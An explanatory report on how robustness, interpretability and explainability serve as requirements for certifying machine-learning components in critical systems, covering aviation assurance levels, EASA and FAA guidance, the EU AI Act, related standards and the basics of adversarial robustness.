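# Robustness, interpretability and explainability as requirements for certifying AI in critical systems

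## What certification asks of a critical system, and why learned models fit it badly

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, railway signals, a car's emergency braking and an infusion pump. In certification, an authority or an assigned assessor judges whether such a system meets its safety requirements before it goes into service. For software, certification has long rested on the assumption that people write down what the program must do and then write the program.

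A learned model gets its behaviour from examples, and its developers often cannot tell why it gave a certain answer or what it would do with a slightly different input. Regulators and engineers have therefore started to ask that such models also keep working when inputs are disturbed or unfamiliar (robustness), work in a way a person can follow (interpretability), or come with a usable account of how they reached an output (explainability).

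Industries differ in how they judge whether a system is safe. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) compares three of them. Carmakers show that a new vehicle model conforms to national and international norms, and they follow the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 voluntarily; no authority certifies a car's equipment part by part. In rail, an independent assessor examines the safety evidence. Aviation sets out its certification steps in the most detail, so an airborne function is the best example.

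### From a hazard to a line of code

Before the design of a large aeroplane is settled, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function could fail and grade each failure by its effect. Total loss of the function that moves the control surfaces, for example, would probably bring the aeroplane down. This failure is therefore classed as catastrophic, a category that Sofema Aviation Services (2023), a training firm, defines by "multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane". Minor failures, as Bentley (2024) summarises the European terms, do not significantly reduce safety and require nothing of the crew beyond what it can easily do.

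The worse the effect, the rarer it has to be. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is its guidance on how to relate the two. The usual figures for large aeroplanes, with the assurance level that normally goes with each class, are these:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
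|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

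A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 330 years to reach a billion hours. The catastrophic class also requires that no single failure can cause the loss, which is why aircraft have more than one flight-control computer.

For software, the last column matters most. A circuit board can break at random, and engineers can estimate how often by testing many copies. Software fails where somebody made a mistake, and nobody has a good way to count the mistakes that remain. So instead of a failure rate, the standards require evidence that the developers looked for mistakes and removed them. The worse the failure would be, the more evidence they require. The assurance level sets the amount, from A, the strictest, down to D. Level E has no objectives.

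Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard that the American and European authorities both accept, to produce certification evidence. They start from high-level requirements (what the software shall do), refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and write the code. They also link every requirement to the code that implements it and every line of code to a requirement that justifies it, as *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains. This practice, called traceability, exposes forgotten requirements and code that nobody asked for.

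Tests also come from the requirements. Chen writes, in an account of the standard's coverage analyses, that each requirement needs test cases for normal operation and for abnormal inputs. This applies to high-level requirements at levels A to D and to low-level requirements at levels A to C. A tool records how much of the code the tests exercise, which is called structural coverage, and the required coverage rises with the level. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, each decision in the code must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A decision with six conditions has 64 combinations of true and false, but seven well-chosen tests are enough in an example from *DO-178C structural coverage analysis* by LDRA, which sells testing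 tools.

Code coverage is a check on the tests and the requirements, and full coverage does not prove the code correct. If tests for every requirement leave some code unexecuted, somebody forgot a test or a requirement, or the code does something that nobody wanted.

### One function, written twice

In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) compare two ways of making a flight-control software routine that returns the sine of an angle. They call it a mock example and admit to exaggerating, but the difference between the two methods is real.

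Programmer A writes the routine by hand, from the opening terms of a series known from calculus (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and so on):

sin(x) ≈ x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

In testing, A tries x = 6 and gets 7.029, although no sine exceeds 1 and the right answer is about −0.28. A can go back through the routine step by step and soon finds the cause, which is that the last term alone contributes almost 28. The error is at most |x|¹¹/11!, which is tiny near zero but grows very quickly for large angles. Since the sine repeats every 2π, A adds a step that shifts any angle outside the range from −π to π back into it by a multiple of 2π. Within that range, the formula guarantees an error below 0.0075, even at points A never tested.

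The repaired routine also fits the coverage rules. Its new step contains one decision with two conditions (x > π or x < −π), and tests at x = 0, 6 and −6 satisfy even the level A criterion for that decision.

Programmer B uses supervised learning, which is learning from examples that include the right answer. B collects angles between −4π and 4π, each with its correct sine, and picks a small neural network. The network is a formula that multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights, adds further numbers, passes the results through a simple non-linear function and combines them. The numbers are arbitrary at first, so the output is nonsense. A training procedure then adjusts them gradually to reduce the average squared error on the examples, which are called the training data. B keeps other examples back as test data, because a network can do well on its training data and badly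 on new examples. Doing well on new examples is called generalisation, and the error on the test data estimates how well the network does this.

Once the estimate is good enough, B freezes the numbers. The learning is therefore offline, meaning that it ends before the system enters service. Delseny et al. and Vidot et al. consider only supervised offline learning. This restriction makes sense because a model that kept changing in flight would soon differ from the one the assessor judged.

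B's network, too, sometimes returns values above 1. B can print out every number in it and still not see which of them is at fault or what to change. Even small networks have this problem. *Neural Network*, the documentation of a learned sine function called sineNet, describes a network with one input, 16 intermediate units and one output. It has 49 adjustable numbers and a largest error of about 0.032. Mathematics can still help at this size, and the same page contains a proof that the output stays within bounds over a whole range of inputs, but the purpose of any single weight remains obscure.

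B has no grounds for trusting the network outside the interval from −4π to 4π. That interval is a simple example of an operational design domain, the engineers' term for the stated conditions in which a system has to work. For a real system, the domain describes part of the world. The 2020 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which Delseny and colleagues cite, at first allowed the function only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

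The comparison is not quite fair, because A uses the fact that the sine repeats and B does not. Tambon and colleagues withhold this fact from B on purpose, since people turn to learning where such knowledge is missing. Nobody needs a network to compute a sine, but A has no series to write down for finding a runway in a camera image.

### Where the chain breaks

The hazard assessment still applies to a neural network, because what happens to the aeroplane when a function fails does not depend on how the function was built. But the assumption that software fails only through mistakes no longer holds. A learned component is a statistical fit to a sample, so it will give some wrong outputs even if everyone did their work properly. Delseny and colleagues argue that where this built-in error is much larger than the tolerable risk, engineering the model more carefully will not solve the problem,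 and something outside the model has to catch the errors.

Requirements such as "detect pedestrians" are also hard to refine. Delseny and colleagues start with a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Looking up "person" leads to "human", and further definitions never produce anything that a programmer could check against pixels. Vidot and colleagues find the same difficulty with runways. No text can describe how a runway looks in every weather and light, so engineers gather millions of images and bet that these will complete the requirement, which makes the data part of the specification. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) had already made the general point that where an application needs a neural network, engineers usually cannot refine its requirements to the low level.

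Without low-level requirements, engineers cannot trace a high-level requirement to the model's weights. They can still trace the code that does the multiplying and adding, which is ordinary code covered by existing standards. B's high-level requirement may be identical to A's, but engineers cannot use it to justify the value of a particular weight, because training adjusted all the weights together to lower the average error.

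Coverage also fails for a network, because it is too easy to achieve. A network's code is mostly a loop of arithmetic that runs much the same way for any input, so a single test case can bring coverage to 100%, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A's first routine had the same weakness. It contained no decisions about its input, so one test at x = 1 would have covered every line without revealing the fault. But each line had a derivation behind it, and A could find the fault by reading. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, and an engineer learns nothing about those from covering the loop. Cofer (2023) concludes that coverage of a network reveals neither unintended behaviour nor missing requirements, which are what engineers measured it to find.

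Researchers tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by counting neurons, the units of the network, instead of lines of code. A set of tests scores 100% when it has activated every neuron at least once. Full neuron coverage is nearly as easy to reach as full line coverage. In experiments cited in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and further testing still revealed new corner-case behaviour after the score had reached 100%.

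### Opaque parts that already fly

Certified aircraft already contain parts that nobody fully understands. Delseny and colleagues examined such precedents to ask why a neural network should have to meet a higher standard. A modern processor, for example, is so complex that the firms installing it treat it partly as a black box. Authorities still accept it because it has been used widely for a long time, the rate of newly found defects is falling, and the instructions it executes are exactly defined. A network trained for one task on one type of aircraft has little of this evidence.

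The Kalman filter, a method for estimating an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, comes closer to a learned model because it is statistical and its behaviour depends on data as well as code. But it has few inputs and contains a model of the physics, and engineers validate it against a standard with detailed tests for that one use. To follow this precedent, the industry would have to write a separate standard for each learned function, which might be workable for a handful of them.

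### Three properties in place of a missing trace

The present set of demands took shape in this search. DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) is a research programme based in Toulouse and Quebec. Its certification workgroup brought together engineers from Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault, Continental and the French railway company SNCF, among others, and asked what properties a learned system would need before anyone could certify it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* is the group's white paper, and it names seven main challenges:

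- probabilistic assessment, or relating a model's measured error to the failure rates of safety analysis
- resilience, or keeping the system going when a component errs
- specifiability, or capturing the intended function in requirements
- data quality and representativeness
- explainability
- robustness
- verifiability, or showing by test or proof that the model meets its requirements

Delseny and colleagues define robustness as the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. They also use the word for giving equivalent responses to similar inputs. DO-178C already requires developers to show that software handles abnormal inputs, but for that software they can say in advance what counts as abnormal.

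Interpretability and explainability are less settled terms. In the narrower usage, a model is interpretable if a person can follow its working directly, as with A's routine or a small decision tree (a branching series of simple questions). Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system reached its output. That information may come from a separate method applied to a model that nobody can follow directly. Tambon and colleagues, however, treat the two as a single challenge, while Delseny and colleagues treat interpretability as a quality of the explanation itself, meaning that its recipient can connect it with what they already know. The narrower usage is worth keeping because a model that an assessor can follow is a different kind of evidence from an explanation of a model that the assessor cannot follow.

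Traceability used to serve the purposes of robustness, interpretability and explainability. Vidot and colleagues observe that classical software did not need explainability because the requirements and the trace already account for every line of code. Interpretability makes up for the low-level requirements missing from learned models. Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers can derive a complete set of these requirements from a trained decision tree and then continue with ordinary development.

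The link to robustness is less obvious. Someone testing ordinary code uses one value to represent a whole class of values that the code treats alike, and can read the code to see where the class ends. A's test at 6, for example, represents other angles above π, which all take the same path. Nobody knows how to define such classes for a network that works on images, and a picture slightly brighter than a tested one may get a different answer. A robustness guarantee that the output cannot change within some distance of a tested input would again give the tester a class, though a small one.

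Many papers support this diagnosis, but not all of them are independent of one another. DEEL backed the review by Tambon and colleagues, and Christophe Gabreau of Airbus worked on both the white paper and the survey with Vidot. Aravantinos and Diehl, in Munich, had reached the same view of traceability three years earlier.

It is less settled how much of each property an authority should require. Delseny and colleagues consider the properties on their list necessary but not sufficient, yet they leave open how far certification needs explainability. They would accept a black-box model where neither the safety assessment nor the component's specification requires explainability. They also suggest that a full formal proof of the top-level requirements could make some of the intermediate evidence unnecessary.

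## How regulators and standards word the three requirements

An authority reviewing an application must decide how much robustness or explainability is enough, a question the DEEL engineers could leave open. Several authorities have now put their requirements in writing, but few of these texts are legally binding yet. Much of the aviation material is guidance or still in draft. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for critical systems have not yet taken effect.

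### Europe's aviation agency starts from objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote down its terms and objectives before it approved any learned system, an approach that Bezzecchi and colleagues call top-down and standards-first. The central text is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue EASA published in March 2024. The paper is not law, and EASA warns in the foreword that it is not definitive guidance either. Applicants can still hardly ignore it, because EASA reports that it already applies the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A special condition is a set of requirements for a single product, which EASA can write when the product has a feature that existing rules did not foresee.

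The levels in the title describe how much authority people give the system. At level 1 it assists by improving what the pilot perceives (1A) or helping the pilot choose (1B), and the pilot makes every decision and carries out every action. At level 2 the system can select and perform actions, but the user oversees it and can override it at any time. At level 3 it has full authority, with a person monitoring from a distance (3A) or nobody involved (3B). These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D, so a system that only gives advice may still need a strict assurance level if bad advice could endanger the aeroplane.

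EASA asks for learning assurance in place of the missing trace from requirement to code. This means all the planned and systematic actions an applicant takes to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and it must generalise well enough and be robust enough. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs from requirements down to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for preparing the data, training the model and verifying it, and calls the result a W-shaped process.

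Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main numbered objectives that set out the details. Applicants set quality requirements for their data, such as completeness and correct labels, and check the data against them (DM-07 and DM-08). They choose performance metrics and test the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions (LM-02 and LM-05). They also show that converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse (LM-06).

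LM-04, which calls for quantified generalisation bounds, is probably the hardest to meet. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can perform in service than it did in testing. For instance, an applicant might show with 99.9% confidence that the error rate in service will exceed the rate measured in testing by no more than two percentage points. Applicants may combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis to establish the bound. They must also show that the model is robust to small disturbances and noise and behaves acceptably in adverse or unusual situations.

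EASA is firmer on explainability than Delseny and colleagues, who would accept some black boxes. It calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". Its definition matches the one given earlier but adds that the information must have the right level of detail and come at the right time. Engineers and investigators need more technical information than pilots do, so EASA sets separate objectives for the two groups.

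EASA concedes that applicants may not always be able to open the black box far enough to satisfy every objective, and the part of its concept paper called safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains. Applicants also do not have to build a model that a person can follow directly. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention more interpretable architectures as one option, alongside heatmaps for image models and rules extracted from a trained network.

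EASA will at first accept supervised learning only in components that contain no items at assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples come without right answers, it will accept only level D. EASA's reasons are that there is little operating experience with the guidance and that nobody has yet settled what evidence would be good enough for some demanding objectives. Under the failure classes described earlier, a learned component may for now contribute to a major failure at worst. EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of an item inside a learned component.

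### From guidance to rules

EASA's first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025, according to a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The notice contains detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice is the first step in a longer rulemaking task, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains.

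The proposal keeps much of the concept paper's caution. According to Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists technical robustness, explainability, risk mitigation and human oversight among the proposal's elements. EASA would limit the criticality of AI systems at first and would not let them keep learning in operation. A company could still retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations once the system is in service.

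The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter terms. It told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. It also wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers. That position is hard to reconcile with level 2, where the system may act on its own under supervision.

Nobody has to comply with the proposal yet. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will then apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

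Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. This version adds level 3 and two techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. In earlier slides, EASA had marked systems more autonomous than level 3 as uncertain and said any work on them would depend on whether the AI Act's article on human oversight permitted them.

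According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA accepts that engineers cannot check every behaviour of a learned system and uses the declared operating conditions as a proxy for traceability. Engineers who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it arose in conditions for which they built the system.

The other idea, net safety benefit, is that an application that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one, if an EASA board agrees. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, and it could not take a system below a fixed minimum level. The argument for it is that certification has traditionally counted the harm from a system's failure but not the accidents the system prevents. But the evidence required would then depend partly on a forecast of benefit, which applicants have a strong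 incentive to make optimistic.

### The FAA looks at the trained model

In the United States, the FAA began by handling AI project by project. In its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA tells applicants to use existing certification processes unless these are clearly inadequate. When a new question comes up, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance for that project and record it in an issue paper. The roadmap favours starting with less critical functions and with models that no longer change after deployment.

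In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Programmer B's sine network from the previous section shows what each would mean:

- **Precision** is how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data, here the known sines.
- **Behaviour** includes the intended outputs within the operational design domain and the unintended outputs outside it, here for angles beyond 4π.
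- **Expected error** is a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions, here for angles it has not met.
- **Level of confidence** is a statistical assessment of how good the model's calculation is.
- **Sensitivity** is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness** means that the modelling data cover the whole range of valid inputs, here every part of the interval from −4π to 4π.

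Of these characteristics, sensitivity is the closest to local robustness. A sine never changes by more than its angle does, so if the output of B's network changed by 0.1 when the angle changed by 0.01, the network would be faulty even if its average error were very low. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics for each system and show that the deployed system meets them.

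The list does not include explainability, and an engineer can assess all six characteristics from the data and the model's outputs without knowing how the network arrives at an answer. The FAA still cares about understanding, however. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the roadmap contains a principle against personifying AI, under which responsibility stays with designers and developers. Certification will require them to show that the system's decisions trace back to requirements and that people can understand or oversee those decisions. Because either understanding or oversight is enough, a model that nobody understands could meet the second condition if a person can overrule it.

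### A joint standard that is late

Manufacturers of ordinary software don't have to prove everything twice, because they can use the shared standard DO-178C. The industry wants a shared standard for machine learning too, and a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324.

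SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee to the FAA, sets out the scope of the standard's first edition. That edition applies to supervised offline learning, and only up to assurance level C. Engineers must still carry out the functional hazard assessment, and if the result calls for level A or B, they cannot use the standard. Human factors and information security are out of scope, so the first edition will offer little help with explanations for pilots or with deliberate attacks on a model.

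For air traffic systems on the ground, the committee's draft covers software that needs more rigorous assurance than EASA's 2024 paper allows. These systems have their own assurance scales, on which a lower number means more rigour. The draft covers software up to level 2 on one scale and level 3 on another. EASA's initial limits exclude both levels, so a developer could follow the standard exactly and still fall outside what EASA said it would accept.

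The standard, ED-324, is behind schedule. A first ballot in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and in August the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. That month, the annual report by EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development. In late October the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and the document on use cases have a target of mid-2027, so early users will have few worked examples.

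Both authorities have reservations about the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried it would arrive too late to support the agency's own rulemaking. The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little weight to the model they deploy. A good process can produce a poor model, and testing the finished model may miss faults that examining the data would have revealed, so each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other.

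### Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies across industries. Three of its requirements for high-risk systems correspond to robustness, interpretability and explainability.

Article 13 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to make those systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and robustness and the circumstances that may reduce them. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system produces no explanations may therefore still comply, as long as deployers can interpret the output.

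Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Explanations can help, and the article mentions interpretation tools but does not require any particular one.

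Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must make systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests backups and other redundancy for this. It places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, though researchers usually place them under robustness. EASA is more specific in its learning assurance, asking applicants for generalisation bounds as well as test results.

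The three articles apply directly to only some critical systems. Under the Act as passed in 2024, providers must comply with them for many medical devices and for safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For aircraft, cars and trains, the Act instead requires EU institutions to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector. Article 108 sets this obligation for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is the result.

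On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which give providers more time. The amendments are in line with a provisional agreement with the Council, which represents the member states. According to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products with their own EU legislation. The amendments also contain a carve-out for machinery.

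Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European standard written to match the law, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding article once the EU has published the standard's reference. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards, and in October 2025 they shortened their procedures in the hope of finishing by the end of 2026. Until the standards are ready, "appropriate" robustness has no agreed technical meaning.

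### Cars, medical devices and general standards

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It complements ISO 26262 and is also voluntary. Ordinary functional safety deals with hardware faults and design mistakes. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers output insufficiencies, which are wrong outputs that a model produces even when everything works as built. Developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from vehicle-level hazards, and these requirements can include properties such as robustness and explainability. They then assemble the evidence into an argument that the component is safe enough.

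The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issues its guidance on AI as recommendations. In a January 2025 draft, it advises manufacturers to describe their model and data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan how they will monitor the device in use. The FDA is cautious about explanations. The principles it published in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts define transparency as clearly communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Under this definition, a manufacturer can be transparent about an opaque model by reporting how well it works and where it fails.

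The FDA is also more open to model changes than the aviation authorities are. A manufacturer can submit a plan that lists the modifications it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish general standards that underlie the rules for particular industries. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways of assessing robustness, and its second, from 2023, covers formal methods. ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers explainability. ISO/IEC (2025) lists the first part of 24029 and TS 6254 as companions to a draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems. Both help engineers choose a method, but neither sets how robust or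 explainable a system must be. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, includes the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 in its overview of AI standards, alongside the ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI.

Definitions of explainability differ. ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary standard, defines it as a system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. The European Defence Agency, which cites that standard, adds the origin of the data. EASA asks for information that is reliable as well as understandable. Reliability matters for safety because a person may easily understand an explanation that misrepresents what the model computed.

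### Who sets the number

Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that the AI Act, the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI all lack a figure for acceptable risk. They want an authority to set an acceptable probability of failure and a range of inputs, so that a statistical test can show whether a model stays within the limit. They are promoting their own testing method, but they are right that the figure is missing. If a provider declares an accuracy of 97%, the Act alone gives an assessor no way to tell whether that is enough.

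Levy and Perl contrast this with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because that limit applies to a whole function and not to the software inside it. Once a model's built-in error counts towards the function's failures, somebody has to work out how many errors the model may make, and aviation has no standard answer either. A single figure in the AI Act would hardly work anyway, because the Act covers uses as different as recruitment software and water supply.

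The table is current as of late 2026. Neither the AI Act nor any of the aviation texts in the table requires developers to choose a model that a person can follow directly.

| Text | Legal force | Robustness | Explainability | Source of any numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, applied through special conditions | Required, with generalisation bounds | Required, for engineers and for users | Applicant's metrics and the safety assessment |
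| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Required | Required | Indicators that the organisation defines |
| FAA's six characteristics | Expectations, settled project by project | Sensitivity, and behaviour outside the domain | Not named | Requirements that the applicant writes |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft, up to level C | Part of learning assurance | Human factors out of scope | Requirements for the whole system |
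| AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Law; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | "Appropriate" level | Output open to interpretation; explanatory features "where applicable" | No general limit; provider declares accuracy |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Possible basis for safety requirements | Possible basis for safety requirements | Manufacturer's safety analysis |
| FDA guidance and principles | Recommendations | Performance across patient groups; monitoring | Logic "when available" | No general limit; FDA reviews each device |
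| ISO/IEC 24029 series and TS 6254 | Voluntary | Methods of assessment | Methods of explanation | Whoever applies the standard |

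## What robustness means, how it is tested and how it is trained

Almost every text in that table mentions robustness, but the word covers several properties, and a model can have one without the others. Delseny and colleagues sort disturbances by their source. Some come from the equipment, such as camera noise or invalid values from a failed sensor. Others come from changes in operating conditions, such as snow hiding the runway markings or a hospital buying a different scanner. The model then receives correct data that look unlike its training data, which engineers call distribution shift. Someone may also alter the input on purpose to make the model fail.

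The model itself can also change, because the computer on the aircraft may store its weights with fewer digits than training produced. Delseny and colleagues warn that even such slight changes can harm the model's behaviour. EASA therefore treats the trained model and the inference model, the version that runs on the final hardware, as two separate things to check.

The authorities also use different terms. *MLEAP*, a research report by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues that EASA commissioned and received in 2024, explains that EASA speaks of stability when the inputs are regular and of robustness when they are adverse. ISO and IEC use "robustness" for both. EASA's slides on the same project (2024) list one objective for the stability of the trained model (LM-12) and another for its robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13). A company that has tested "robustness" in the ISO sense therefore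 still has to work out which of EASA's objectives its test supports.

### Choosing a distance

Local robustness is the property with the clearest definition. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x′ is an altered input, ‖x′ − x‖ is its distance from the original input x, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change the engineer wants to allow. A model that passes for every change up to ε also passes for sensor noise no larger than ε. This is why Vidot and colleagues include noise and faulty sensors under "adversarial robustness", although no adversary is involved.

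The definition is incomplete until someone chooses how to measure distance. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image researchers most often use the maximum distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. A typical limit is 8/255. Digital images usually store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so this limit lets every value in the image change by up to eight levels.

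No such distance matches what a person would call "looking the same". If a photograph of a runway becomes 20 levels brighter, a pilot sees the same runway, but the change far exceeds the limit of 8/255. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but can greatly change the values along every sharp edge. The limit can also allow changes that alter what a person sees. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people small images that an attack had altered within 8/255. They estimated from this small study that about 10% of such images no longer fit their original label for a human viewer.

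A model that is robust under one distance measure may not be robust under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across distance measures in ten models.

### Two numbers, then thousands

A classifier with only two inputs shows how the choice of distance works. It computes the score

2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

and gives the label "positive" if the score is above zero. The weights are 2 and −1, and the offset is −0.5. For the input (1, 1) the score is 0.5, so the label is positive.

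The Euclidean distance to the boundary, where the score is zero, is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. This rule follows from the treatment of linear classifiers in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). The length is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.236, so the distance is 0.5/2.236, or about 0.224. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.8, 1.1), and no change shorter than the distance to it can alter the label.

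Suppose instead that each coordinate may move by up to ε. The worst change lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the score by 2ε + ε = 3ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.5/3, so the label stays the same as long as each coordinate moves by less than about 0.167. Both figures are exact because the classifier is linear. Such guarantees are much harder to obtain for a neural network.

An image has far more than two inputs. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear classifier gives each number a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Someone who knows the weights can move every number by 8/255, or eight levels of brightness, in the direction that lowers the score. Each move lowers it by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by 0.96. Just over four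 levels would be enough to overturn a score of 0.5.

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If each number moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than under the deliberate change. A model can therefore pass a thorough test on noisy pictures and still fail when someone chooses the direction of each change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this explanation and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong. When they made each pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the brightness range, choosing whichever direction hurt the classifier more, it got 99% wrong, although people can still read the altered digits. They argued that neural networks fail in the same way because their designers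 build them to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), however, argues that adversarial examples exist wherever the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the size of the image, so the number of inputs may not be the real cause. The two-input classifier supports this. If (0, 0) belongs to the negative class, the classifier labels it correctly, with a score of −0.5. But the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 also separates the two points, and its boundary is 0.707 away from each of them, more than three times as far as the first classifier's. Neither classifier makes any errors on the data, so ordinary training does little to favor the safer one.

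More recent work measures how widely images can vary while a network still assigns them to the same class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, generated images that an ordinary network assigned to one class with over 90% confidence. For CIFAR-10, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 or 20. Most of the generated images look like noise to a person. If the images a network classifies as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a lorry has one of them close by. Across 18 networks, robustness was higher where the generated images varied in fewer directions.

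### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training makes the model practise on altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

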